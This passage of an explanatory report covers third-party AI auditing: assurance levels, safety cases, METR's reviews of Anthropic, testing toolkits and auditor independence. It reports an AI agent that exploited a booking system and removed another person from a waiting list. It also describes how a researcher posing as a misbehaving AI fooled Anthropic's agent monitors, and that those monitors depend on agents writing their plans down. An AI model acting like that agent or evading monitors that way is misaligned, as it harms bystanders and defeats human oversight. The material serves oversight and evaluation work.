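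| Governance records | Who approved a release, and what they knew about its risks | That people wrote down the important discussions |
| Staff interviews | Whether people work in the way the records describe | That employees speak freely |

The right-hand column gets shorter when an auditor combines several kinds of access. For example, an engineer may mention a training run that does not appear in the compute logs, or the logs may show heavy use on a weekend when managers said nothing was running.

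Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access, since weights copied by an auditor could be stolen and details of the training process are valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. For information too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyse the files and give the auditors a summary. The auditors would then need to check that the company had not influenced the summary or withheld files from the system.

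### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor could verify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them:

| Level | What the auditor examines | Reliance on the company's word | Can the auditor rule out deception? | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with limited non-public information | Heavy | No | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
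| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Lower | No | Yes, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Much lower | Not fully | No |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with the strongest checks | Minimal | Yes, for any deception large enough to matter | No |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI or would benefit from more audits, among them the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but the levels make it easier to criticise a weak audit. If a developer announces an "independent audit" at AAL-1, readers can tell that the auditors relied mostly on what the developer told them.

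Higher levels take longer. An auditor can run a set of tests on one system in days or weeks, but following decisions through a large company takes months, and the stronger forms of checking may never end because the company keeps changing. Even a narrow inquiry can be slow. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic to test a single safeguard, the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

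The top two levels are out of reach because an auditor would have to show that nothing important is missing. A dishonest developer could keep a second set of records or train an undisclosed model on rented chips, and interviews may not reveal this if only a few employees know. Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced a reply, but not what the company's other chips are doing. Secure hardware could help account for those chips, but only if the company can't tamper with it. Few auditors have the expertise for such work, and companies have little practice in granting the access it requires. Brundage and colleagues want developers to begin pilot audits at AAL-3 now, so that the methods are ready when needed.

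### When a finding should expire

An AI company may change its model the day after an audit, whereas last year's accounts stay the same after an auditor signs them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

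For the chatbot, the auditor might write that the overdose result holds only for one version of the model and its instructions, for questions in English, and as long as a pharmacist checks every prescription. The result would lapse when the supplier installed a new version, however soon after the test. If the health service began offering the chatbot in Polish, the result would still hold for English but wouldn't cover questions in Polish.

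A company could not repeat the whole audit after every small change, so different parts need different timetables. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors can examine them in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious accident should trigger a review of whatever it affects. Software can check continuously for small changes in the system's settings or behaviour. The finding about the chatbot supplier's approval procedures could then remain valid even after the finding about overdoses no longer was.

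### Safety cases

A **safety case** is a written explanation of how an auditor's test results, interviews and records support a conclusion. It is an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Take the claim that the chatbot will recommend an overdose to patients in no more than one in a million conversations. Tests alone would need about three million conversations without a failure to support it. The supplier instead argues from two safeguards:

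- The model recommends an overdose in at most 1 of 1,000 conversations. The evidence is 3,000 test conversations without a failure.
- A separate filter stops at least 999 of every 1,000 overdose recommendations. The evidence is a test in which engineers fed it 3,000 overdoses and it blocked them all.
- The two safeguards fail independently, so the combined rate is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

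The third step has no supporting evidence yet, and a critic would attack it first. Both the model and the filter look up maximum doses in the same drug database. Suppose that wrong entries cause 10% of the model's overdose recommendations. The filter will pass all of these, because it compares the dose with the same wrong number. Even if the first two steps are correct, the combined failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000, or 100 overdose recommendations a day instead of one.

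To repair the argument, the supplier could give the filter a second database from another source, or show that pharmacists check every entry. The claim about pharmacists concerns the organisation, so the auditor would look for evidence in staff interviews and approval records. The argument also has a smaller statistical problem. Each of the two limits comes from a method that can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 10%.

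Writing the argument down makes such mistakes easier to find, but a critic can only challenge the steps the developer shows them. A developer also has an incentive to start from the conclusion it wants and look for evidence to support it, so an independent reviewer is valuable.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's August report is structured much like a safety case, though its subject is far more difficult. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic uses eight numbered claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning that they could not do much harm without someone noticing. Others are that hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that if it did exist, Anthropic's safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

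If, for illustration, "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to stop it is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. That is high for a catastrophe, so the argument also needs the first claim, that the models lack the ability to cause one. If models become more capable, that claim weakens and the argument depends more on the others.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The only company material they relied on was the internal version of the report, which includes material that Anthropic left out of the public version. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made small wording changes after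 hearing the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. It agreed mainly because of the first of the eight claims, that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. The review covers models as they stood in July, and a more capable model could remove the main reason for agreeing even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

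Jurkovic and colleagues still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A report of low risk, like a red team that finds nothing, is weak evidence of safety if the company would probably have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor who had read only the published report would have been too confident in the monitoring.

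In METR's earlier test of the monitoring software, the METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI model and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. The monitors can read much of what an AI agent writes while it works, and they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read those notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to beat the monitors. That conclusion would need to be reassessed if models learned to plan without writing their plans down.

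In May, METR had similarly agreed with another of Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for it. The company's February report had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model, or any less capable one, automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. In both cases, little of METR's agreement came from the company's own argument.

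### What more access changed

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR published the misalignment review, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. The misalignment review did not benefit from this access because METR had agreed the review's terms earlier.

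The first results of a high-access assessment came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets this threshold to give itself time to prepare before the danger becomes serious, so a warning loses much of its value when it comes nearly four months later, as METR's did.

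Closer access also made the evidence harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic removed nothing from the lightweight October review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much more internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

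Brundage and colleagues would accept some of this secrecy, since they expect the public to receive summaries while boards, executives and sometimes regulators read the full report. Cotra (2026), who studies the risks of advanced AI, is less comfortable with it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If the methods are still in dispute, other researchers need to see the evidence to improve them.

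This objection is stronger for misalignment than for most of what an organisational audit covers. Auditors have long checked whether staff approved a change or whether a stolen password would open a server, but they have no comparable experience of judging a model's hidden aims. METR found that much of the evidence it saw inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

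## Toolkits and catalogues for trustworthy AI

Few organisations will ever have evaluators like METR's working in their offices. Most start with tools they can download, and governments, companies and researchers now offer many free programs and templates for checking AI. These make checks cheaper, but someone still has to decide what to check and act on the results.

### Six kinds of tool

| Kind | What it does | Examples |
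|---|---|---|
| Test runner | Sends inputs to a system, scores the outputs and saves the results | Inspect, Project Moonshot |
| Fairness or explanation library | Calculates gaps between groups, or estimates which inputs drove a prediction | AI Fairness 360, SHAP |
| Documentation template | Gives developers standard headings to fill in | Model cards, datasheets |
| Monitoring software | Records what a live system does and sends an alert when it changes | Evidently |
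| Self-assessment questionnaire | Takes a project team through questions about risk | ALTAI, Canada's impact assessment |
| Catalogue | Lists other tools, or examples of their use | The OECD's catalogue, the UK's *Portfolio* |

A **model card** describes what a model is for, how well it performs for different groups, and where it fails. A **datasheet** records where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it leaves out. The hospital could use a datasheet for the X-ray model's training data to find out whether the images came from scanners like its own. Developers fill in both documents themselves, so a reader may not be able to spot a careless entry without checking it against the files.

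Questionnaires have the same weakness. ALTAI, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published in 2020, is a list of questions that an organisation answers about its own system. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) benchmarked ALTAI and 12 other frameworks for auditing or assuring AI. They found that the frameworks centred on documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that AI agents require. Their own framework did well on the same benchmark, which they had also designed.

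Monitoring software could supply some of the missing evidence. For the medicines chatbot, it could alert the supplier when the dose filter suddenly blocks more answers than usual. Someone would have to decide beforehand how big an increase matters and who must respond.

### AI Verify, from upload to report

Singapore's AI Verify combines technical tests with a questionnaire. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency responsible for the country's digital industries, launched it in 2022 and made the code public in 2023. Its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, now runs the project. The toolkit tests models that classify or predict from tables or images, but not language models.

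Suppose a bank wants to check a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Following the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide*, it installs the software on its own computer, so the model and the data can stay inside the bank. It uploads the model, a test dataset and the correct answers. Some tests also need data that represent the wider population. The bank can then run three kinds of test, which the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes:

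- **Fairness tests** compare the model's error rates between groups that the bank selects. The bank picks the measure by working through a decision tree.
- **Explainability tests** estimate how much each input, such as income, affects the predictions.
- **Robustness tests** alter the test data in ways meant to change the model's predictions, then measure its accuracy again.

The bank's staff also go through a checklist of 85 items under 11 principles, which range from transparency to human oversight. They answer "Yes", "No" or "Not applicable" to each item, and "Yes" means the bank has documents to support it. The software combines the answers and test results into a report, with standard explanations and recommendations.

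The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample report for a fictional lender, which answered "Yes" to 32 items, "No" to 29 and "Not applicable" to 24. The summary page lists all three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished them. The model's accuracy, first reported on page 12 of 71, was 50%, no better than chance, and fell to 26% on the altered data.

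The lender chose to test fairness by comparing how often the model's predictions were wrong for each gender. The gap was 4 percentage points for one kind of prediction and 1 point for the other. No further action is recommended if the lender considers the gap acceptable. Race is also among the eight inputs that influenced the predictions, but the lender tested fairness only for gender. The advice beside the list of inputs is to consider sharing the list with stakeholders, and it includes no warning about using race to decide who gets a loan.

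These results come from mock data rather than a real lender, but they show how much the format leaves up to the company. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and therefore has no pass or fail. A real lender with the same results could truthfully announce that it had tested its model with AI Verify. An independent assessor can also use the toolkit, and would be better placed to question the choice of test data and read the documents behind each "Yes".

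### Moonshot and Inspect

The AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, a separate tool for applications built on language models, in May 2024. Users connect it to their application and choose between benchmarks and red teaming. One sample question in the foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* is whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. Nasi lemak is a Malay dish, and a general knowledge test written elsewhere would probably not include this question.

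Moonshot's core benchmarks come from IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing these applications. They cover five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to manipulate the system. The guidelines advise users to report margins of error and examine each failure. The supplier of the medicines chatbot could use Moonshot to check whether the chatbot reveals other patients' details, but would still have to write its own questions about doses. A good score on the standard benchmarks would not certify that the chatbot's advice was safe.

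Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released as open-source software in 2024, is for people who write their own evaluations. An evaluation has three main parts. The dataset contains the inputs and usually the expected answers. The solver determines how the model works on each input, for example by giving a single reply or by using tools over many steps. The scorer grades the result by matching text or using another model. Inspect logs the messages and scores, so a second researcher can see whether a model really failed or the test cut it off, as the output limit did in Epoch's experiment. Inspect has no equivalent of AI Verify's checklist, and the user decides which risks to test and what score is good enough.

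The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a joint exercise in which its members tested a model with both Moonshot and Inspect. They recorded settings such as the limit on output length to discuss how differences in method affected the results. Comparing scores from two tools requires the same information, because a gap may come from the settings rather than the models.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

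Most benchmarks test a model by itself, but a hospital or bank relies on a whole application, with its own documents, instructions and filters. In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation started a pilot to find out what testing such applications requires. The pilot brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed an application and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of all the participants were based in Singapore. Each application had to be in real use or intended for real use, and an outside firm had to test it.

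The applications included a virtual assistant at Changi Airport, a tool for screening job candidates and a service that checks messages for scams. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five people outside it. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), inaccurate or incomplete output was a priority risk in at least 15 of the 17 cases, ahead of unsafe content and breaches of industry-specific rules.

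At Changi General Hospital, the application summarised patients' medical reports and recommended follow-up checks. A standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, so a summary that misstated the number of polyps found in a colonoscopy could still score well. The tester, SoftServe, also compared the extracted facts with a list approved by a medical expert, then ran the facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. When the application's recommendation was wrong, these steps could help show whether it had misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

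Even a metric with a familiar name can be ambiguous. Testers often measure "faithfulness", which can mean either that the source supports a statement or that the source doesn't contradict it. If a report never mentions allergies, the summary "no known allergies" fails by the first definition and passes by the second.

In 13 of the 17 cases, the participants struggled to find or create suitable test data. Five cases had problems with the connection to the application, five had problems with confidentiality, and in three the same test gave different results when repeated. The participants also spent so long deciding what to test that most ran only a few hundred test cases, too few to rule out rare failures.

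People can easily overestimate such tests. A tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. One of the pilot report's guest articles, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, states that about 10,000 are enough, but 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of catching such a failure.

The organisers chose not to see the test results. This may have made companies more willing to take part, but it means the pilot can't show how many applications had serious faults.

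### What followed the pilot

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Singapore's regulators can observe the tests if the participants agree, but they are not expected to tell a company whether its results satisfy the law.

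The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot also wanted common standards, so that two testers would reach the same result for the same system. The finished Starter Kit came out in January 2026. In April, Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

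In October 2026, IMDA added a starter kit for AI agents, and the foundation named the first five testing firms it had accredited. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that, while trying to book a gym class for its user, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place might have counted this as a success. The new kit therefore also covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions.

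### Catalogues without endorsement

A company that doesn't know which tool it needs can look in a catalogue. One of the largest public catalogues is the *Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. People who work on AI anywhere in the world can share tools through it. Organisations contribute case studies to the UK's *Portfolio* by emailing them to DSIT, and readers can search them by technique, sector and regulatory principle.

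Like DSIT, the OECD does not endorse what it lists, and its disclaimer adds that it does not vet the tools. DSIT planned for the OECD catalogue to include the UK case studies, so a firm could appear on two official websites without either body endorsing its product. Firms also have little reason to submit a case study in which their technique failed. The catalogues help buyers find out what exists, but buyers have to look elsewhere for evidence that a tool works.

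### The 38% figure

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) warns that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The figure comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a study for the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit research group.

Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 tools and related documents, mainly from governments and international organisations, and found that 18 met their definition of an AI governance tool. They searched these for three methods that other researchers had criticised. One was the four-fifths rule from US hiring, including software based on it. The other two, SHAP and LIME, estimate which inputs led a model to its prediction. Seven of the 18 tools (39%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of the three.

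The UK government's wording is stronger than this evidence supports. Kaye and Dixon counted mentions of the methods, and did not measure whether anyone used them or came to harm. They included a framework from the US Government Accountability Office because it mentioned AI Fairness 360, a library whose many methods include one based on the four-fifths rule. They also included guidance from Singapore's central bank, although a related document warned that explanation methods can introduce bias. Kaye and Dixon counted the OECD's whole catalogue as one tool, although their table lists 15 of its entries that use the criticised methods. Without SHAP and LIME, the total would fall from seven to four. The sample also came from public bodies, whereas the UK government cited the figure in a passage about assurance tools on the market.

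AI Fairness 360, which IBM originally developed, includes a "Disparate Impact Remover" whose documentation cites research based on the 80% threshold, or four-fifths rule, from US guidelines. Nothing prevents a lender in another country from applying that threshold to loans. If the lender approves 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, which meets the rule, but the lender rejects women four times as often as men. The rule was meant for hiring, where employers usually reject most applicants. When most people are accepted, comparing rejection rates may reveal much more. Meeting the US threshold also doesn't show that the lender has complied with its own country's law.

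SHAP can mislead in a different way, because it can correctly describe what a model uses without showing that the model's decisions are fair. It estimates each input's contribution to a prediction by comparing the model's predictions with and without that input, across many combinations of the other inputs. If the lender removes race from the model but keeps postcodes that closely track it, SHAP will give race no weight because the model no longer uses it directly, but the model may still reject applicants of one race more often. The current version of AI Verify, one of the seven tools in the study, still includes SHAP.

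Kaye and Dixon want developers to state where a tool should and should not be used, publish the results of any quality tests, and name the tool's funders. They also want the hosts of catalogues to act as gatekeepers. These changes would make the listings more informative, but hosts would need staff who could judge the tools, and a mistaken approval might do more damage than the present disclaimers.

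### Do the tools change what companies do?

Free software removes only a small part of the cost of an assessment. Many of the tests in the Singapore pilot took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, while spending on computing appears to have been modest. Ten of the testers used their own proprietary platforms anyway. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* notes, "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part." Most of the work was choosing the tests and interpreting the results.

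Open tools also let outsiders repeat a test. If the medicines chatbot's supplier publishes its Moonshot results and settings, the health service can run the same benchmarks and compare the results. But when the supplier does the testing alone, it can try ten versions of the hidden instructions and publish only the best result, and the log of that run doesn't show how many others were left out. The supplier can also launch the chatbot whatever the result.

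There is little direct evidence that tools change practice. Three organisations from the pilot (Changi General Hospital, the software company Fourtitude and the technology firm NCS) later joined the Sandbox with different testers, which suggests that they found outside testing worthwhile. Fourtitude and its second tester reported that they could not simply copy safeguards from other systems and had to consider local sensitivities about religion, race and royalty for Fourtitude's customer service chatbot (AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections, insights and readiness for 2026* (2025)). Testing therefore seems to have influenced the design, but their summary gives no failure rates from before and after.

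The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* describes a trial in late 2024 in which staff from 21 Australian government agencies used a draft impact assessment tool. The agencies had volunteered, so their experience is a poor guide to how the tool would work in an agency that didn't want to use it. Assigning a tool to some projects at random, as Kim and colleagues suggested for their audit procedure, would give stronger evidence. Companies could also take the simpler step of rerunning the same tests after fixing the faults and publishing both sets of results. The second run would cost very little with a free test runner.

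## Keeping assessors competent and independent

Rerunning a test after a repair is useful only if someone competent runs it and reports the result honestly. An outside assessor ought to help, but the company it assesses usually chooses and pays it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations that can easily become financially dependent on the AI companies they evaluate. Buyers also have few ways to tell a skilled assessor from a poor one.

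### How a company can influence its auditor

If the medicines chatbot's supplier needs a favourable audit to keep its contract with the health service, it can ask several firms how they would test the chatbot and hire the one with the easiest test. Being able to choose helps the supplier even if every firm is honest and equally skilled. If the chatbot has a serious fault and each auditor has a 20% chance of missing it, a supplier that commissions one audit has a 20% chance of a clean report, while one that can commission up to five and show the health service only a clean one has a 67% chance.

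The supplier can also narrow the scope, for example to questions in English about the ten most common drugs. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let companies technically keep their commitments while leaving critical risks unexamined.

Many audit firms also sell advice to the companies they audit, and they can earn more from the advice than from the audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen both fees.

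Finally, the contract may let the supplier decide what the public sees. Most assessments of frontier AI are done under confidential contracts that each developer negotiates separately, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who the assessor was. In New York, employers could pay for a bias audit and then withhold a bad result.

An assessor that takes no money from developers still needs their permission to examine the next model. Brundage and colleagues think this may lead assessors to soften their conclusions. METR's criticisms of Anthropic show that an assessor can resist this pressure, but outsiders cannot see what an assessor chose to leave out of its report.

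Defenders of client-paid auditing reply that auditors have reputations to protect. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the campaign group Transparency Coalition, gives the example of Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But Andersen's collapse came too late to protect Enron's investors. A bad AI audit may also be harder to expose, because if a chatbot recommends an overdose six months after a clean report, the auditor can blame an update.

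### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which about half of 473 plants were randomly assigned to a different system.

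The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements. Independent technicians then measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the technicians' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. They already knew how to measure pollution, so the old system's main problem was incentives rather than skill.

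The plants responded by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. The changes might work better together than separately. Suppose an honest bad report would lose the auditor a client worth $100,000, while a false report has a 20% chance of being re-checked and drawing a $300,000 penalty. The expected penalty is only $60,000, so the auditor still gains by lying. If the auditor has no client to lose, a much smaller penalty is enough to deter a false report.

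### What carries over to AI

A government could assign AI auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, as in Gujarat. Re-checks are harder to copy. Emissions have a standard unit, an agreed method of measurement and a legal limit, so a large gap between two readings taken close together suggests that something went wrong. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how likely an AI model is to deceive its users, so two auditors who disagree about this may both be competent and honest. Paying auditors to agree with the re-check could then encourage them to give the conventional answer.

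A second auditor can check some parts of an AI audit by repeating the measurement, as with a pollution reading. They can recalculate an impact ratio from the same data, look up the same ten database changes, or rerun 3,000 test conversations on the same version of a chatbot. Re-checks could begin with these parts. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having a second auditor repeat the whole audit with the same access. If auditors often disagreed, readers would at least learn how much a conclusion depended on the auditor.

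Honest reports reduced emissions in Gujarat, probably because the auditors worked for a regulator that could punish polluters. An honest bias audit in New York has less force because the city's law sets no minimum impact ratio.

Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, most of them in a handful of specialised organisations. A random draw could assign experts on biological weapons to look for deceptive behaviour. A fund would have to draw only from assessors qualified for the task, and for some tasks there may be just two or three.

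### Other payers and stricter rules

Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to having the auditee pay: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, or a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one because there is so little evidence, but they find insurers promising, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. That incentive extends only to losses the insurer covers, so an insurer whose policy excludes catastrophic AI failures has little reason to pay anyone to look for them.

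The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a single body to handle accreditation, funding and independence. It argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models, but the point about vendors is sound.

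If auditees keep paying their auditors, rules can limit the effect on auditors' independence. Other professions often treat a client as a threat once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and make people wait before moving between an auditor and its client. A recent employee of the client could still do narrow technical work on the audit under someone else's direction, since few other people have the expertise.

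Assessors have begun to write such rules for themselves. In December 2025, METR and seven other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published an independence standard called AEF-1. More than 100 people signed the forum's open letter about assessors who work inside frontier companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks developers to give evaluators full editorial control and to use ones that they don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment contingent on the findings.

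Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its check on employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, so a developer could offer an evaluator a much better salary halfway through the evaluation. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Tighter disclosure rules could close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer, because evaluators will want to be invited back as long as developers decide whom to invite.

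### Three ways to control quality

An independent assessor can still be incompetent. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government said that the quality of the assurance services on sale was unclear. Certificates in AI assurance skills existed, but none came from an organisation that the national accreditation service, UKAS, had accredited. The roadmap compared three remedies:

| Remedy | What it checks | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
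|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's knowledge and skills | The UK Cyber Security Council's professional standard | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | Needs courses and qualifications that are still scarce |
| Process certification | A method, such as a procedure for bias audits | A possible certificate for bias tests that follow ISO/IEC 24027 | Different firms' services become more consistent | Slow, costly and hard to update |
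| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality at a specific task | UKAS's pilot for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | Buyers in other countries recognise it | Few suitable standards exist |

The government chose to begin with people, mainly because the other two remedies depend on standards that are unfinished or that few firms have adopted. Certifying a method now could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and would make it harder for a firm to improve the method later. Certification could also be too expensive for small firms. In cyber security, certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have decided against it because of the cost. Assurance firms also offer such varied services that a single set of accreditation requirements would be unlikely to fit them all.

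Certifying people also takes time. Research for the government by the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train their auditors in-house and that newcomers have no clear route into the work. The roadmap therefore ruled out creating a regulated profession immediately. It proposed that a consortium spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information assessors need from clients. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature.

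The consortium launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it and leads the work on professional standards. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are responsible for measurement and innovation, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, runs an industry advisory group. Given the June launch, the first-year tasks run until about mid-2027, so in late 2026 a British buyer still can't ask for an auditor certified under the scheme.

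The Gujarat results suggest a limit to this approach. The same auditors reported truthfully or falsely depending on who chose and paid them, and certification doesn't change who does either. A code of ethics may help an auditor refuse a client's improper request, but the client can still hire a different auditor the next year.

### An auditor of auditors

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" about the independent assessments in the White House's accord with AI companies. The question is a good one, although Desai runs an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter entry rules.

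In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, oversees the firms that audit listed companies. Accreditation mostly establishes that a firm is able to do good work, but PCAOB inspectors also review individual audits to check whether it did. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It would write standards for auditors, inspect their work, and withdraw accreditation from those who fail. A government would approve the standards, giving them legal authority. The body could still pay more than government salaries, so it could compete with AI companies for staff. To keep it independent, they suggest several sources of funding, a board with many members from outside the AI and audit industries, and a role for more than one government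 in appointing the board.

These safeguards matter because an oversight body can be compromised too. In 2019 the accountancy firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG got the lists with help from former PCAOB employees it had hired.

An AI version of the PCAOB would also have less detailed standards to compare audits with than the PCAOB does. Its inspectors could often establish only that the auditor ran the promised tests, kept records and described the limits of the evidence honestly, though even this would catch auditors who skip the work.

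### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. Senate Bill 813 creates a status that auditors may apply for, and Assembly Bill 1405 requires some auditors to register with the state. Accounts of the laws differ, partly because the bills changed so much. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version that gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by an AI model if a private body had certified it. A later analysis by the California State Assembly describes a new state commission with two tiers of standards, but the final law contains none of these earlier provisions.

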